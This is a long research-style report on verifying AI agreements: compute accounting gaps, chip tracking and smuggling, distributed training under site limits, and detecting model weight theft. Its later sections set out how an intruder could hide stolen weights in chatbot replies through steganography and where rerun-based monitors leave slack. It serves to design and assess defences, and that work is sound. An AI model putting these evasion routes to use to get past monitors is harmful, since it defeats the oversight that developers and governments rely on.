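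These disclosures are meant to support a limit on the share of compute used for capability research. In the blog version of the plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly and repeatedly improves AI, by about a year. They aren't very confident in any given detail of the plan.

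Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. If a forbidden run began on the first day of a reporting period, 14 days would pass before the period ended. The company would then have to write the report and the auditor would have to check it. If that took another week, the public would hear about the run on day 21, which is early enough for a regulator to stop a 58-day run but not a 13-day one. The company's own logs would show the job much earlier, so an auditor with continuous access to them could avoid most of the delay.

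Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. A misclassified project that used 10% of the compute in that category would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of appearing at least once in 30 draws, and one that used 1% would have a 26% chance. A reader would still have to recognise that the project was misclassified, which might be difficult from a short description.

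Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method wouldn't be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get around it. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, though no company has yet tried such a system. An error of 6% of total compute could mean that a company under a 15% cap was spending 21% on capability research, which is still far below the 64% in the example.

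Cankaya wouldn't accept totals like these as proof that a rival government was complying. A company's total training compute, or the share it uses for inference, reveals little about whether it has trained a forbidden model or used a permitted one for a banned purpose, so Cankaya's system records individual pieces of work. Dean and Larsen's problem is closer to financial auditing, where a court can punish the company's executives and its employees may talk. They want the disclosures to carry legal liability as soon as possible, for instance by including them in financial reports.

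### What fits inside an accounting gap

If monitors can't account for just 5% of a million chips, 50,000 are free for other work. At the chip speed and utilization assumed earlier, those chips would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. The table shows other gaps, for the same chips and for faster B200s using 8-bit arithmetic.

| Share of a million chips unaccounted for | Chips | Time for 10^26 FLOP at 10^15 per chip | Time on B200s, 8-bit |
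|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60,000 | 48 days | 11 days |
| 5% | 50,000 | 58 days | 13 days |
| 1% | 10,000 | 289 days | 64 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1.8 years |

Faster reporting doesn't help detect a run that is smaller than the error the auditor accepts as normal. During the 58 days, a company would publish about four reports, and the forbidden run would be within that error in each of them. The yearly plutonium accounts have the same weakness. A detection deadline for audited disclosures would therefore need to state the smallest run it covers.

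Averaging repeated reports reduces random error. If each fortnightly figure were off by 6% at random, the average of a year's 26 reports would be off by a little over 1%. Errors that always go in the same direction don't average out, and deliberate misreporting would almost certainly be of this kind. Auditors would have to look for it in other ways, such as comparing the logs with electricity use.

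If a developer won't spend more than two years on one model, as Rahman assumes, ruling out a run of 10^26 FLOP would require keeping the unexplained share of a million chips below about 0.4% for the slower chips and 0.09% for the B200s. Dean and Larsen's 6% is about 15 times too high for the slower chips and nearly 70 times too high for the B200s.

These calculations assume the worst case, in which somebody uses the whole gap for a single run on well-connected chips. A real 6% error might consist of thousands of misfiled jobs and idle machines in different buildings, which nobody could easily combine. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think that cloud companies could probably detect customers who split or modify their work to avoid regulation. The gap also matters less if the dangerous amount of compute is larger. At 10^27 FLOP, the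 run on 50,000 of the slower chips would take 19 months.

Bandwidth limits and power sensors could narrow the gap, because a monitor doesn't need to know what every chip was doing to tell that a thousand of them weren't training together. The best reason to combine methods is probably that recomputation might catch a false description within the hour, while the sensors would cover chips that the operator had described as idle.

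### Approved models only, or approved training too?

People who design these systems disagree about what the chips should be allowed to do. Inference-only verification would confirm that monitored chips run only models from an approved list. Training verification would check permitted training against agreed rules, such as a limit on FLOP. Plan A starts with inference only and adds verified training later.

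An inference-only rule is easier to check. The operator gives the monitor a fixed list of models, and the monitor checks whether each recorded output matches one of them. Inspectors don't have to understand the research or decide whether an unfamiliar program is safe. Each check is also small, so recomputation takes minutes instead of days. Cankaya argues that a system able to catch an approved model doing banned work could also catch secret training, as long as the rerun accounts for the network traffic.

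The rule is also blunt because it stops all training on the monitored chips. A hospital would have to wait to adapt a model to its own scans, and a developer couldn't retrain a model to fix a safety problem. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, thinks this approach is worth working on but warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into it. Lui accepts that verifying training is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

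The choice depends on what governments are likely to agree to. Inference-only checks suit a complete pause, but they would be of little use for Larsen and Dean's 15% cap, under which companies would keep training models every day, or for MIRI's draft treaty, which permits training below its thresholds. If the inference-only tools were the only ones ready, governments that wanted a milder agreement might have no way to verify it. Starting with inference still makes engineering sense, because both approaches need taps, secure records and trusted computers.

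Lifland raises a problem that affects both. If an agreement only delays large training runs, researchers can keep improving their algorithms, and unused improvements accumulate. Progress could then come suddenly when someone is allowed to train. To prevent that, monitors would also have to watch small experiments, which are much harder to find through an accounting gap than a run on 50,000 chips. An inference-only rule would stop these experiments on monitored chips if the checks were sensitive enough to detect them.

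The choice of rule also affects how much warning monitors get. Under an inference-only rule, any training is a breach, so monitors have the whole run to notice it. Under a rule that permits training up to a limit, monitors could still act in time if the operator had declared the run and they were following its progress, but they would have to prepare to stop it while it was still permitted.

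## How soon can hidden chips be found?

Taps, sensors and reruns in a declared data centre can't detect chips that the monitor doesn't know about. A government might leave some of its chips undeclared when an agreement starts, or buy smuggled chips afterwards. With the right equipment, monitors could notice within a day or so that a registered chip had disappeared. But finding chips that were never registered could take years, depending mostly on how many there are and how much space and power they need.

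### Following a chip from the factory

A chip register is easiest to start at the factory, because only a few companies make advanced chips. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres partly for that reason, and partly because many data centres don't train AI. Each chip would have a serial number, and its owner would have to report every sale and move, and when it was scrapped.

At the data centre, inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with the register, so an operator couldn't count the same chips at two sites. They could then seal the racks and put cameras on the exits to check that no chips left before the next visit. Inspections like these could start immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, as long as the owner lets the inspectors in.

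A chip could also help prove its location. A server at a known address sends it a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. A slow answer proves little, because networks are often slow. The method can show which part of the world a chip is in, but not which building. If every chip had to answer once a day, the monitor would know within a day that one had stopped responding.

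Chips in use today don't have this feature, and Rahman points out that owners couldn't add it to many of them, so those chips would lack it until they wear out. MIRI adds that current security wouldn't stop a well-funded attacker from extracting the key and faking the location.

Krawec discusses AI versions of three of the 24 IAEA tools in detail. The hardware inventory ranks lowest, since nobody has the authority to demand one. Krawec suggests keeping inventories confidential, as the IAEA does with countries' declarations, so that companies are more willing to submit them. Voluntary reports get a medium rating because developers already publish some information about their models.

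The most feasible of the three is a copy of the IAEA's Open Source Information System. This database collects news, journal articles and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check them by hand. An AI version could include data on chip shipments and patents, and independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It might well produce leads on hidden sites, but someone would still have to visit them to count the chips.

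### What a gap in the record costs

Suppose the cameras fail at a data centre with 100,000 chips. Inspectors would notice an empty slot, so their main worry is that someone has replaced working chips with dummies. To check, they have to test a random sample of the chips. The formula used earlier for cans of plutonium gives the sample size they need for a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy.

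| Chips replaced | Chips to test | Working days for ten inspectors | What the missing chips could do in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 | Less than one | 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | 2,280 | Two to three | 10^23 FLOP |
| 16 | 13,400 | 14 | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP |

The third column assumes each inspector tests 12 chips an hour, eight hours a day. The last column uses the same older chips as before.

MIRI's draft agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that 1,000 missing chips could reach in a month. The recount would take less than a day, and most of the delay comes before anyone knows that chips are missing. If the cameras send live pictures, monitors know at once, but if inspectors collect the recordings on monthly visits, the chips may have been gone for a month.

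Many gaps would have innocent causes. Rahman cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B, in which hardware failed about once every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have 48 failures a day. If one in ten meant replacing a chip, the site would send about 140 chips a month for repair or scrap, and someone would have to track them all.

Ordinary theft also makes it harder to tell whether missing chips are a sign of cheating. Fortune (2026) describes a black market in data-centre hardware and reports that sheriff's investigators recovered $1.3 million worth of equipment after finding two trailers outside Chicago. An honest operator might have to report missing chips fairly often, and governments couldn't treat each report as a treaty crisis.

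### How long smuggled chips went unnoticed

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rules since. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match the chips' combined speed) in cases alleged by indictments and press investigations through the end of 2025.

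In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The indictment was public by April 2026, so detecting those shipments took about a year at most. Officials had suspicions earlier and put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges came out.

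In the second case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia counted the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI doesn't assume that the other 50,000 reached China. The gap grew by an average of at least 1,400 chips a month, so comparing the import records with a monthly count would probably have revealed it much sooner.

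Epoch AI estimates that the Supermicro servers are equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. If they were all installed in one well-connected data centre, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three weeks, far less than the year they were missing. There is no sign that anyone did this. Dealers in China told reporters about orders of a few hundred chips, or sometimes a couple of thousand.

These are also only the cases that came to light. Epoch AI assumes, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, though it thinks the true share could be from 10% to 80%. Combining this with reports of sales inside China, it estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If a quarter is right, nobody has yet found the other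 three-quarters, so the average delay is much longer than the known cases suggest.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, includes draft export rules for an AI chip notification requirement. This would at least give officials records to compare with what they find on site.

### Looking for data centres from space

A large data centre is hard to conceal while it is being built. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images of a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's announcements. An image from 3 May 2024 shows two construction clearings, more than five months before the company announced the project in October. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from that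 month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

Data centres typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so an analyst who recognised one in its first months would have a year or more before anyone could train a model there. But in this study the analyst already knew the location and went back through old pictures. Few people would recognise a cleared patch of desert as a future AI data centre, and the study concludes that ordinary satellite photographs aren't well suited to finding data centres from scratch.

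More pictures wouldn't solve that problem. According to Good Authority, the company that supplied the pictures of China's new missile silos already claims to photograph all the Earth's land every day. Heat might be a better clue than shape. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal pictures with a resolution of 3.5 metres, but nobody has yet shown how well thermal imaging works for data centres.

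The study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones can fit inside ordinary commercial buildings. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis has about 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. At that rate, 50 MW is enough for 33,000 chips and 100 MW for 67,000. With the older chips, a 50 MW site would finish a 10^26 run in 87 days and a 100 MW site in 43. A site too small for satellites to find reliably can therefore still be big enough for a very large run.

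Epoch AI's public map of data centres has a similar gap. As of November 2025, it covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI warned that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Its researchers often estimate a site's power from its cooling fans, and the true cooling capacity can be half or double the estimate.

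Intelligence agencies also have informants and intercepted messages, but their record on hidden weapons is mixed. Around 1960 American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and satellites then found only a handful. Western analysts underestimated the Soviet warhead stockpile, however. Russia's atomic energy minister said in 1993 that it had peaked at 45,000, about 12,000 more than they had believed, so they had missed roughly a quarter of it.

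Even successful searches have been slow. The United States, Britain and France exposed Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in September 2009, about three years after Iran had resumed building it, though their spies had known about it for some of that time. The plant didn't begin enriching uranium until two years after it was exposed. An AI developer who moved chips into an existing building would probably need much less time to start using them.

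### Plan A's hidden one per cent

Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, includes an estimate of how many chips China could hide. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Assuming that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently, the project estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range), or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

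Even 200,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about two weeks. The AI Futures Project worries less about how many chips a hidden project has than about how that number compares with everyone else's. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while open AI research has around 100 million, or 200 times as many. The hidden researchers would therefore fall behind unless they learned of better algorithms. That is one reason Plan A lets AI improve mainly through more chips, which can't leak the way algorithms do.

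The project thinks monitors would very likely detect a covert effort of this size. But it is very confident of ruling one out only by 2040, 11 years after the deal, with the help of better lie detectors and verification tools.

The initial chip count may be the weakest part of Plan A. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute. By the plan's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet, and core work on physical inspection has not started or is not on track. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips already make up about 3% of the world's compute. China could choose to declare those chips, but outsiders would have no reliable list to check the declaration against.

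### Training spread over many small sites

A hidden project doesn't have to keep its chips together. In newer training methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites average their results, so they communicate far less often. Rahman built a simulator to see what a well-funded developer could achieve this way while keeping every site within the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft. The simulated sites use ordinary internet connections, thousands of times slower than those inside a data centre. Rahman's measure of the result is

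useful compute = compute performed × η × χ

Here η is the share of the work left after the losses from training at separate sites. Most of the loss comes from averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart, which can waste 10% to 85% of the work. The factor χ corrects for the size of the model. A small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer trains a small one for too long.

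| Compute after distribution losses (η) | Sites | Useful compute, after correcting for model size (χ) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

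A developer can break MIRI's limit cheaply, but training a powerful model is expensive. In the last row, the developer spends $3.8 billion on hardware to get a model about as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a normal data centre. Rahman thinks the correction for model size is too harsh when the mismatch between a model's size and its amount of training is modest, because developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run.

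All these runs take about two years. Rahman gets that limit from a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 ÷ (growth in chip performance + growth in algorithms + growth in spending)

The growth rates are continuous yearly rates. A training run longer than T would be outperformed by one that started later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. At today's growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the draft agreement chips would improve by 6% a year, algorithms by 50% and spending by 3%, which makes T 740 days. An agreement that slows progress therefore gives cheats more time to train and monitors more time to find them.

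Rahman's claim that even six-month runs would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins is true of the larger networks but not of the two-site network, which would reach only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, below the draft's limit for a new model. The results for the largest networks are much less certain, because Rahman fitted the main loss factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model, and the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, which may not be true for the largest runs in the table.

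### A memory limit and other countermeasures

MIRI's original limit counts only the speed of the chips. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the limit with 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s have. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second test, which would also require a site to register if its chips had more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

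In Rahman's simulations, the memory limit cuts the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. The developer would need about five times as many sites to get an equally good model. MIRI said in April 2026 that the limit would nearly double the cost, but Rahman later estimated the increase at roughly 50% for a 10^25 run. The limit should affect few legitimate users, since research workstations and standard eight-chip servers are well below it.

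The change matters most in the middle of the table. The cheapest networks Rahman found for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already have no more memory per site than 16 H100s, so the new rule wouldn't affect them.

The main value of the extra sites is that they give monitors more chances to find one. As an illustration, suppose each site had a 1% chance per year of exposure, perhaps because a technician talked or an inspector visited. The time until monitors had a 90% chance of finding at least one site would be

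229 years ÷ number of sites

For 34 sites that is nearly seven years, much longer than the run. With five times as many sites it falls to 16 months, within the two years. It is about four and a half months for 625 sites and 18 days for 4,706. Two sites would almost certainly escape notice. These figures assume the sites' chances of exposure are independent. Finding one site could also lead investigators to the others, though Rahman warns that the network could keep training after losing a few. Inspectors should therefore visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

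Rahman rates a chip register with location checks as the best countermeasure, highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. Whistleblower programmes also rate highly against private groups, because a spread-out network needs many technicians, but they would do less against a foreign government, whose employees are harder to reach. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty, and the Senate has passed a bill that would use a similar scheme against chip smuggling.

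Surprise inspections get a medium rating, and they probably need tips to work. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 short-notice inspections each per year. If inspectors picked 18 server rooms at random out of 5,000, and 34 of those were hidden sites, they would have about a 12% chance of reaching at least one hidden site. Rahman advises against monitoring internet traffic, because it would reveal very little, and against capping everyone's connection speed, because it would be an extreme burden on the public.

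A developer might instead rent chips from several cloud companies. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies could host the largest training runs, and note that cloud companies already record how many servers a customer uses and how much data goes in and out. If the companies also checked customers' identities and pooled their records, they could look for a single run split across several accounts. Seferis and Fist would count the system as a success if it forced the run to take three years or more, because the rest of the field would have advanced past it by then. That reasoning wouldn't hold during a pause, when the rest of the field wouldn't be advancing.

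### Detection times by size of operation

The table gives a rough judgment for each kind of operation.

| Operation | Likely time to detection | Time needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 registered chips leave a monitored site | Days with live cameras, otherwise until the next visit | 7.9 years |
| New data centre of 100 MW or more | Months after building starts, if analysts know where to look | 43 days or less once it opens |
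| 33,000 to 67,000 unregistered chips in an existing building | About a year, or much longer | 43 to 87 days |
| Thousands of small sites | Weeks to months | About two years |
| A few dozen small sites | Years, or never | Out of reach within two years |

The unregistered chips in an existing building are the worst case for monitors, because the training run could end months before anyone found them. Monitors have the best chance of noticing during the preparations, when someone has to buy tens of thousands of chips and arrange enough power for a small town. The few dozen small sites are even harder to find, but they would need two years to train a model that leading developers have long since surpassed. This makes them less worrying only as long as a model of that size remains harmless.

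## Can the theft of model weights be noticed before it is complete?

Anyone who can't get enough chips to train a powerful model could steal one instead. Nobody can reliably recall a stolen copy, so monitors have to act before the last part of the file leaves the building.

Stopping a theft halfway is still worth a lot. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that part of a model is far less valuable to a thief than the whole. The deadline is then the length of the transfer:

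transfer time = size of the weights in bits ÷ bits sent per second

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 560 billion bits, or 70 GB. Stealing a copy takes a little over nine minutes at 1 gigabit per second, or three and a half years at 5 kilobits per second.

| Speed of the connection | 70 billion weights (70 GB) | 1 trillion weights (1 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 56 seconds | 13 minutes |
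| 1 gigabit per second | 9 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 16 hours | 9 days |
| 5 kilobits per second | 3.5 years | 51 years |

Compressing the weights first shortens all of these times, in some cases from months to days, according to Brown and colleagues.

Nobody is going to hold a meeting during a nine-minute theft. At the speeds in the top two rows, only equipment that cuts the connection automatically could stop the smaller model from getting out. The bottom row leaves years, so the most useful thing a defender can do is probably to slow the transfer down. (This doesn't help against somebody who copies the file onto a portable drive and walks out with it. Stopping that takes guards, locked racks and searches at the door.)

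### Limits on outgoing data

A chatbot company sends out little data. Models write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words and average about 4 bytes each in English. A service that produces a billion tokens a day therefore sends about 4 GB of text, an average of 370 kilobits per second. If the company capped outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief who took over the entire connection would need more than 17 days to send the 70 GB model. Customers would get no answers during that time, and someone would surely notice the outage.

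The same limit is much weaker for a popular service. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day must be allowed to send out 4,000 GB of text a day, and a thief using the whole connection could send out the model in 25 minutes. Voice and video require even larger allowances. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it limits the outgoing bandwidth of the systems holding its weights and requires a second person to authorise access to them.

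Data can also leave a building by routes other than the network cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers whether treaty inspectors could close those routes in a rival government's data centre. It proposes limiting hidden routes to a few kilobits per second, which costs far less than sealing them completely. The parts might cost less than 1% of the price of the computers, but that estimate comes from a three-week study, and the design still needs testing by people trying to defeat it.

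A leak that takes years, like a slow training run, matters less while AI is advancing quickly than during a long pause. If AI development stopped at today's models for ten years, a thief who took three and a half years to steal the weights would still end up with one of the best models in existence.

### Rerunning the answers

An output limit does not stop an intruder from hiding information in permitted traffic. An intruder who controls the server can slightly alter the model's choice of words so that a reply still reads normally but carries a small piece of the weights to an accomplice. Hiding one message inside another is called steganography.

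*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes rerunning a model to detect stolen weights hidden in its replies. A chatbot chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers all follow from a starting number called the seed. Anyone who reruns the same model with the same question and seed should get nearly the same reply. The company records every question, reply and seed, and a separate trusted server reruns a secret random sample. Checking a reply takes less computation than writing one because the checker already has the whole text and can test every token at once.

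The match is only approximate because of the rounding differences described earlier for declared data centres. Rinberg and colleagues work out how much information an intruder could hide in that slack. If the checker would accept only one token at some point in the reply, the intruder has no choice there and can hide nothing. If it would accept two, the intruder can hide one bit. Over a whole reply,

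largest possible leak = log₂(tokens accepted in first place) + log₂(tokens accepted in second place) + …

In the experiments, only about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible outcome. If each of those allowed two choices, a 100-token reply could carry about two bits. Without any check, an intruder could in principle choose every token from the model's whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the same reply could carry about 1,700 bits.

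They tested the method on four freely downloadable models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 real questions that people had asked chatbots and replies of at most 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four, the check cut the possible leak to less than 0.5% of what it would be without the check, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model by hiding it in 1,000 GB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

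This bound is attractive because it doesn't require guessing the intruder's method. It holds only if the intruder can't reach the checker or the records, can't predict the sample, and has no other way to get the weights out. It also doesn't apply to a model whose normal, untampered output gives away its own weights, since a rerun would produce the same output.

The bound also applies only to thieves who want to stay hidden. A thief who controls thousands of servers and doesn't mind setting off an alarm could send a fraction of the weights from each and finish before anyone reacted. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the company could hold each reply until it has passed the check. This would prevent such a theft, but every customer would wait longer, and the company would have to check every reply instead of a sample.

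A small sample is enough to detect slower thefts, as it is for forbidden training runs. If a service sends 500 million messages a day and 1% of them carry stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 would catch about 1,000 of them each day.

### From odd words to an alarm

Deciding when to raise the alarm is harder. Rinberg and colleagues report a false positive rate of under 1% per token in their abstract, but 0.01% in their introduction. Across a billion checked tokens, that would be up to 10 million false flags or 100,000, and a security team can't investigate even the smaller number one by one. Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how many flags should count as an alarm.

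Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a rule for detecting this kind of theft. They found that between 41% and 87% of honest replies, depending on the model, contained at least one token that differed in the rerun, so a single mismatch is almost no evidence of theft. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If each reply had a 1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one in 250 replies would be 92%.

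Their monitor keeps a running score instead. It starts at 1, and after each reply the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. If q is 10% and λ is 5, a suspicious reply multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. At that rate, honest traffic gives an average multiplier of 1 (0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5), so the score doesn't tend to grow. But four suspicious replies and one clean one would raise it from 1 to about 460.

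The alarm goes off at 200. Because the score doesn't grow on average in honest traffic, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200, or 0.5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that they have underestimated q. The total is a 1% bound on ever raising a false alarm, which is a much stronger promise than 1% per day or per reply. (The real monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different degree of mismatch, and adjusts λ as it goes along.)

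The monitor was tested on four models. For each model, 1,000 streams of 250 replies were drawn at random from a pool of recorded replies, both honest and tampered with. The weaker of two simulated attackers didn't know the random numbers behind the model's choices. The monitor detected this attacker in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model, and never raised an alarm on the honest streams.

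The better-informed attacker knew the random numbers and could make the tampering look more like ordinary rounding noise. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected every stream from this attacker that leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected none, even at 0.030 bits per token. Replies without a leak vary more between runs on the second model, which makes a leak harder to detect.

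The same tests included an alarm set to go off at the first token classed as "dangerous" under Rinberg and colleagues' rule. It gave false alarms in at least 98% of the honest streams and missed the weaker attacker completely. Rinberg and colleagues had never recommended this alarm, so the result counts against a crude use of their method more than against the bound on leakage.

The new results are also weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would be, because all the streams for a given test come from the same 250 replies. And the 1% bound holds only if the honest replies used to estimate q resemble later traffic. New software, new chips or a different mix of customers could require a new estimate. If the intruder was already leaking weights when the company recorded the supposedly honest replies, the monitor will treat the leak as normal.

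### What a slow leak can carry

How much an undetected leak of 0.03 bits per token matters depends on how much text the service produces. A model with 30 billion weights at 8 bits each is 240 billion bits. A service that produces a billion tokens a day would leak 30 million bits a day, so the theft would take 8,000 days.

| Tokens sent per day | 30 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
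| 1 billion | 22 years | 730 years |
| 100 billion | 80 days | 7 years |
| 1 trillion | 8 days | 9 months |

So a monitor that protects a small service very well could still let a thief steal the same model from a very large one in just over a week. The table assumes the worst case, in which every reply carries stolen data and the thief collects all of them. If the thief's accounts received only 1% of the replies, the theft would take 800 days instead of eight. A company could therefore slow a theft considerably by limiting how much text any group of related customers can receive.

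The slowdown that protects a huge file does almost nothing for a short secret. At the same rate, a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, which is fewer than 20 replies of the greatest length used in the tests. Thiergart (2025) makes a similar point about research methods in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights. Such methods can sometimes be written in a few lines of code and are harder to guard than the weights. By the time a monitor has gathered enough evidence, a short secret has already leaked, so the only real protection is to keep such secrets off the servers that handle customers' requests.

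### A register of copies, keys and access

Counting the original weights can't reveal a theft, so continuity of knowledge has to come from a complete record of where the weights have been. The record would need to list every copy (including backups and test versions), every key that can decrypt a copy, and every time a person or program opened one.

Such a register would allow a kind of bookkeeping after all, in which recorded loads of the model are checked against approved ones. Suppose that 500 servers each load the model once a day for approved work, and the storage system records 501 loads. A count like that should have no measurement error, so staff would have reason to investigate the extra load the same day. The storage system would have to keep its own records where someone who had broken into the servers could not edit them, since an intruder could otherwise delete the extra entry.

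Monitoring access to encryption keys matters as much as monitoring copies of the weights. If a thief takes an encrypted file but not the key, the owner can encrypt the remaining copies with a new key and destroy the old one, leaving the thief with 70 GB of unreadable data. This is the only case in which an owner can more or less undo the theft, and monitors have to detect it before the thief gets the key. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server may never need the key.

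The register would also have to cover weights held outside the developer's own buildings. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are no more secure than the cloud companies that host them. A developer that rents servers would need those cloud companies to report copies and access in the same detail, including access by the cloud companies' own staff. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which would be very hard to include in any register.

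If the record has a gap, the owner can only use the transfer formula to calculate how much somebody could have copied during that time. In an hour without records, somebody could copy the 70 GB model six times over a 1 gigabit per second connection, but only about 2 MB at 5 kilobits per second. Strict output limits therefore make gaps in the record much less serious.

Brown and colleagues also tested forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights, and found that they take few resources and are fairly robust. If each registered copy carried its own mark, the owner of a stolen model could tell which copy had leaked. But the owner would first have to obtain the stolen weights, so watermarks help to find the culprit but don't help to notice the theft before it is complete.

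### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best evidence on detection times comes from ordinary companies. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median intruder was inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days, and some intruders who used a tool called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. In 48% of cases the victim first heard about the intrusion from somebody else.

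Dividing the size of a model by these times gives the fastest outflow at which the copy would still be incomplete when somebody noticed.

| Time before anyone notices | 70 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median, all intrusions) | 460 kilobits per second | 6.6 megabits per second |
| 122 days (median, espionage) | 53 kilobits per second | 760 kilobits per second |
| 400 days (BRICKSTORM) | 16 kilobits per second | 230 kilobits per second |

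Half of all intruders stay longer than the median, so a careful company would set its limits well below these figures. Brown and colleagues assume a constant daily chance of detection, which also gives a rough idea of how much a slower transfer helps. If half of all spies are still undetected after 122 days, a theft that takes one day succeeds more than 99% of the time. Slowing it to 200 days, as in Rinberg and colleagues' example, cuts the success rate to 32%. The theft would have to take 405 days for the success rate to fall to 10%.

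AI companies may do better than this. They know what they most need to guard, and a very large outgoing transfer is easier to spot than an intruder quietly reading email. But Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so the true detection times are probably longer. The world's best intelligence services are also likely to be among those trying to steal a frontier model.

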